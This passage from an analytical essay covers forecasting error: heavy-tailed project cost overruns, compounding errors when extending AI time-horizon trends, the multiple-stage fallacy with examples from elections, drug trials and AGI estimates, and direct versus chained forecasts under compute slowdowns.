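Delays and overruns also tend to be lopsided, because a project can finish years late but not much earlier than planned. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 information technology projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Among the 4,677 with usable cost data, the median project cost exactly what was planned. The mean was 1.8 times the planned cost, because a small number of projects went far over budget. The worst overrun was on a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

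If nine out of ten projects cost what was planned and the tenth costs nine times as much, the average cost is 1.8 times the plan, although none of the projects has a cost close to that average.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that costs above twice the budget follow a power law, in which very large overruns are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Under their estimated curve, a project that has reached twice its budget has a 41% chance of reaching four times its budget and a 5% chance of reaching 20 times. This distribution has infinite variance, so a standard deviation calculated from past projects will tend to keep rising as more projects are added, and is a poor guide to the risk of an extreme overrun.

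Schedule overruns, measured for 962 projects, had a thinner but still long tail. Suppose a data center planned for 12 months followed the same curve. Once it had passed 13 months, it would have an even chance of taking more than 17.5 months in total, and the average would be 23. If it were still unfinished after 24 months, it would have an even chance of taking more than 32. The later the project became, the more additional delay a forecaster should expect.

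Nobody has shown that data centers follow this curve. In the Federal Reserve economists' data, construction times for large projects were only slightly skewed, though those times excluded unfinished projects. The wait from plan to start was more skewed. The IT sample could also understate the problem, since it excluded terminated projects and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted agreed to share data.

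Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the long tail comes from links between components. In their simulation of a 300-part system, an overrun in one part spread to the parts that depended on it. Most parts had few links or none, but one affected 75 others directly. The total costs followed a power law even though the original overruns didn't. The simulation shows that links can produce such a tail, but the researchers had built a few heavily connected parts into it.

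They also tested a lognormal curve against the largest cost overruns and rejected it. If errors in AI forecasts have similar tails, a combined factor of 3.8 may describe the middle 80% of outcomes well but greatly understate the probability of the worst ones.

### A wrong growth rate

Extending a trend compounds one error again and again. METR's doubling time is 89 days when measured from 2024 and 196 days when measured from 2019. A forecaster who extends these rates for two years, or 730 days, gets very different growth factors:

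2^(730 ÷ 89) = 295

2^(730 ÷ 196) = 13

From Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the faster rate leads to tasks of about nine work months after two years, and the slower rate to tasks of less than two work weeks. The forecasts differ by a factor of 4.7 after one year and 22 after two.

The difference is smaller when expressed in dates. One work month is 167 hours, about 31 times the starting horizon, which takes 4.97 doublings. Models reach that length in February 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, and in July 2028, about 17 months later, if each takes 196 days. For a work year of 2,000 hours, the dates are December 2027 and June 2030, which are 30 months apart. Each further doubling adds 107 days to the gap, so the error in the date grows linearly while the error in the amount grows exponentially.

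A mistake about the starting level shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If the true horizon was 160 minutes instead of 320, each date moves later by one doubling time, which is 89 or 196 days. The starting level therefore matters most for near dates and the growth rate for distant ones.

METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. The two ends of that interval give dates about nine months apart for when AI can complete tasks that take a person a work month. Starting the trend in 2019 rather than 2024 shifts the date by almost twice as much, and a confidence interval calculated for one of those periods doesn't account for uncertainty about the start year.

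### Six steps at 80%

A forecaster can also divide an event into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a new AI product will be in wide use by 2028 only if a site gets power, its chips arrive, the training run works, the model passes its safety tests, the developer releases it and customers buy it. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of wide use by 2028 is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people who reason like this often get far too low a number, and he calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his objection and replies to it. Yudkowsky points to three errors:

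- **Ignoring what earlier successes reveal.** Suppose there is an even chance that conditions for AI companies are good, with 95% odds at every step, or bad, with 65% odds. Each step looks like an 80% step from the outside. But the chance that all six succeed is (0.95⁶ + 0.65⁶) ÷ 2, or 41%. After five successes, conditions are probably good, and the sixth step has a 91% chance.
- **Leaving out other routes.** A site might get power from the grid, with an 80% chance, or from its own turbines, with an independent 60% chance. It then has a 92% chance of getting power somehow, which raises the total for the six steps from 26% to 30%.
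- **Avoiding extreme probabilities.** If a skeptic splits each step in two and people still say 80% for each, the total falls to 0.8¹², or 7%. Nothing about the product has changed. To keep the original total, each half step would need about 89%.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. According to Morris (2016), Silver compared Trump at the time with earlier short-lived candidates such as Herman Cain. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Based on Silver's original numbers, Trump's chance of passing the other two was 25%, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

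In a post-mortem quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. An average chance of 71% per stage would have given 12.5%, the midpoint of his later figures. Modest errors at each stage had therefore made the total about six times too low by his own later standard. Trump's victory is some evidence for the higher estimate, but it is only one case, and Yudkowsky chose it because the forecast had failed.

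### Testing the objection

jefftk agrees that people can misuse the method, but argues that it is still a good way to think about an uncertain event. Yudkowsky had criticized his estimate of the chance that someone frozen after death could be revived. jefftk replied that he had estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and that he saw no other plausible route. He did concede that it is hard to imagine having watched those steps succeed. An early version of his estimate also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of causing failure.

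He also points out that businesses routinely use chains to estimate what share of people will complete every step toward a purchase, and says these estimates are fairly accurate. Their probabilities come from counting people who reached each step, so they already take earlier successes into account.

Drug development provides a better-documented test, because a drug normally has to pass three phases of trials before approval. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, analyzed industry trials from 2000 to 2015. When they followed each drug's path for a particular disease, 13.8% of the programs that entered the first phase ended in approval. When they instead calculated a success rate for each phase and multiplied the rates, they got 6.9%, half the first figure. Their *Corrigendum* (2018) lists errors in figures for the later phases, but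 not in these totals.

This result comes from gaps in trial databases, so it doesn't support Yudkowsky as strongly as it seems to. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 1, 50 go on to phase 2, 20 to phase 3, and 10 win approval, so the true approval rate is 10%. Now suppose the database is missing the phase 2 records of 10 drugs that reached phase 3. It shows 40 of the 100 drugs reaching phase 2 and 10 of those 40 reaching phase 3. It still shows all 20 drugs in phase 3, with 10 winning approval. Multiplying 40%, 25% and 50% gives an approval rate of 5%.

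Wong and colleagues note that the two methods should agree when no transitions are missing. The error came from gaps in the data, which lowered two of the rates, and not from multiplying the rates together. Their own figure of 13.8% also depends on the assumption that a drug passed a missing phase if it appeared in a later one.

Measuring the success rate at each stage can also show where projects fail, which the overall rate alone can't. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes an industry analysis that put the overall chance of approval at 9.6%, with only 30.7% of drugs getting through phase 2.

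In AI forecasting, people have to guess most of the probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten of them and got 0.4%. Their estimates ranged from 95% for avoiding a severe depression to 16% for running AGI at less than $25 an hour per human equivalent. They admitted that a framework with ten steps is almost bound to give a low number, but denied making the errors Yudkowsky describes. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world. They also thought that success at the early steps would make war and regulation more likely, which made some later steps harder.

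Their claim holds up better than the number of steps suggests. The five possible derailments of progress lower the total only from 1.1% to 0.4%. Their 46% chance that industry could produce enough chips and power is still doubtful, because it depends heavily on how much computing an AGI needs. That step assumes AGI is already cheap to run, which makes a modest need more likely. But even at 90%, the total would be only 0.8%.

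The result is much more sensitive to a general tendency to guess low. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. Raising it to 79% would bring their product to 10%, the bottom of the range given by the essay contest's judges. Nobody has records of earlier AGI projects to check which average is more accurate.

Forecasters can measure only some steps in the chain from chips to users. They can count how many planned data centers break ground, but not how many finished models never ship. A forecast that combines the two is only as reliable as its guess about unshipped models.

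### What keeps errors from growing

Errors grow when a forecaster multiplies uncertain quantities, but they can shrink when she adds up many projects. If a list has 25 equally large sites and each power estimate has an independent 80% error factor of 1.4, the total is likely to be within about 7% of the true value. This works only for errors that differ from site to site. Epoch AI uses a default overhead of 1.2 for all very large cloud companies. If the true figure is 1.3, the estimate of their total facility power will be about 8% too low, however many sites are on the list.

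Opposite errors can also cancel. SynMax's old list came close to the right total because the projects it missed nearly made up for the ones that were late. That was partly luck, but some errors offset each other because they are linked. For example, a developer that finds more efficient training methods may need a smaller part of its site for one run, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests. If the errors in the share used for training and in algorithmic efficiency have a correlation of −0.5, the combined factor in the first example falls from 3.8 to 2.8.

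The most dependable remedy is to update the estimate whenever the result of a stage becomes known. With six independent steps at 80% each, the chance of overall success rises from 26% at the start to 51% after three successes and 80% after five. In the example with good and bad conditions, it reaches 91% after five, because those successes also suggest that conditions are good for the last step. Silver could have made the same kind of correction after each stage that Trump passed.

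Re-estimation also limits the error from a wrong growth rate. Forecasts based on doubling times of 89 and 196 days differ by a factor of 22 after two years but only 2.2 after six months. A forecaster who starts again from a new measurement every six months avoids the larger error. This doesn't help a power company that must decide now whether to build a plant, because it can't wait for measurements from 2028.

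### Skipping the middle of the chain

Another way to avoid compounding is to make a direct forecast, which leaves out the intermediate stages. For example, a forecaster can predict next year's time horizon by extending the trend in METR's past results, without estimating chips, data centers or training runs. This works when the omitted stages keep changing at their usual pace, because the trend already includes their combined effect.

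Forecasting the time horizon directly can reduce the error substantially. In the first example, the chain's error factor of 3.8 corresponded to about seven months, not counting the error from converting computing into a time horizon. For a direct forecast one year ahead, METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time gives an error factor of roughly 1.5. Including the uncertainty about Opus 4.5's starting horizon raises it to about 2.3, or five months of growth. On these assumptions, the direct forecast has the smaller error, but two of the chain's three error factors are assumed, and smaller ones could reverse the result.

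A middle step can also help if researchers can measure it well, as a general measure of ability did in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest.

A direct forecast fails when a hidden stage changes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examined what would happen to METR's trend if computing grew more slowly. In their model, a longer time horizon comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. This leads to a simple rule:

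Future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth falls by half, a time horizon that used to double every seven months will double every 14. Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows around 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

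The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is shorter today, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 after 28 months, when four doublings have taken place. A milestone that needs five doublings then comes after 42 months instead of 35, and one that needs eight comes after 84 months instead of 56.

The past trend couldn't have revealed this bottleneck. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at steady, nearly equal rates until 2025, so a straight line fits the horizons equally well whether or not compute caused the growth. For separate evidence, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training methods were nearly the same. Time horizons rose with compute at similar rates in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation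 within each combination of family and benchmark. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, though less after the researchers adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They don't consider the result decisive.

The chain also depends on an assumption that the direct forecast doesn't need. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power for experiments is the only limit on algorithmic progress. If researchers' work also matters and keeps growing at its old pace, growth in the time horizon will slow less than their rule predicts. AI that does research could weaken the rule further. METR's finding that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against the assumption, at least for that company and period.

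OpenAI's projected computing stays close to the old trend until about 2028. Until then the two forecasts nearly agree, so time-horizon results from 2027 will be weak evidence about which one is right.
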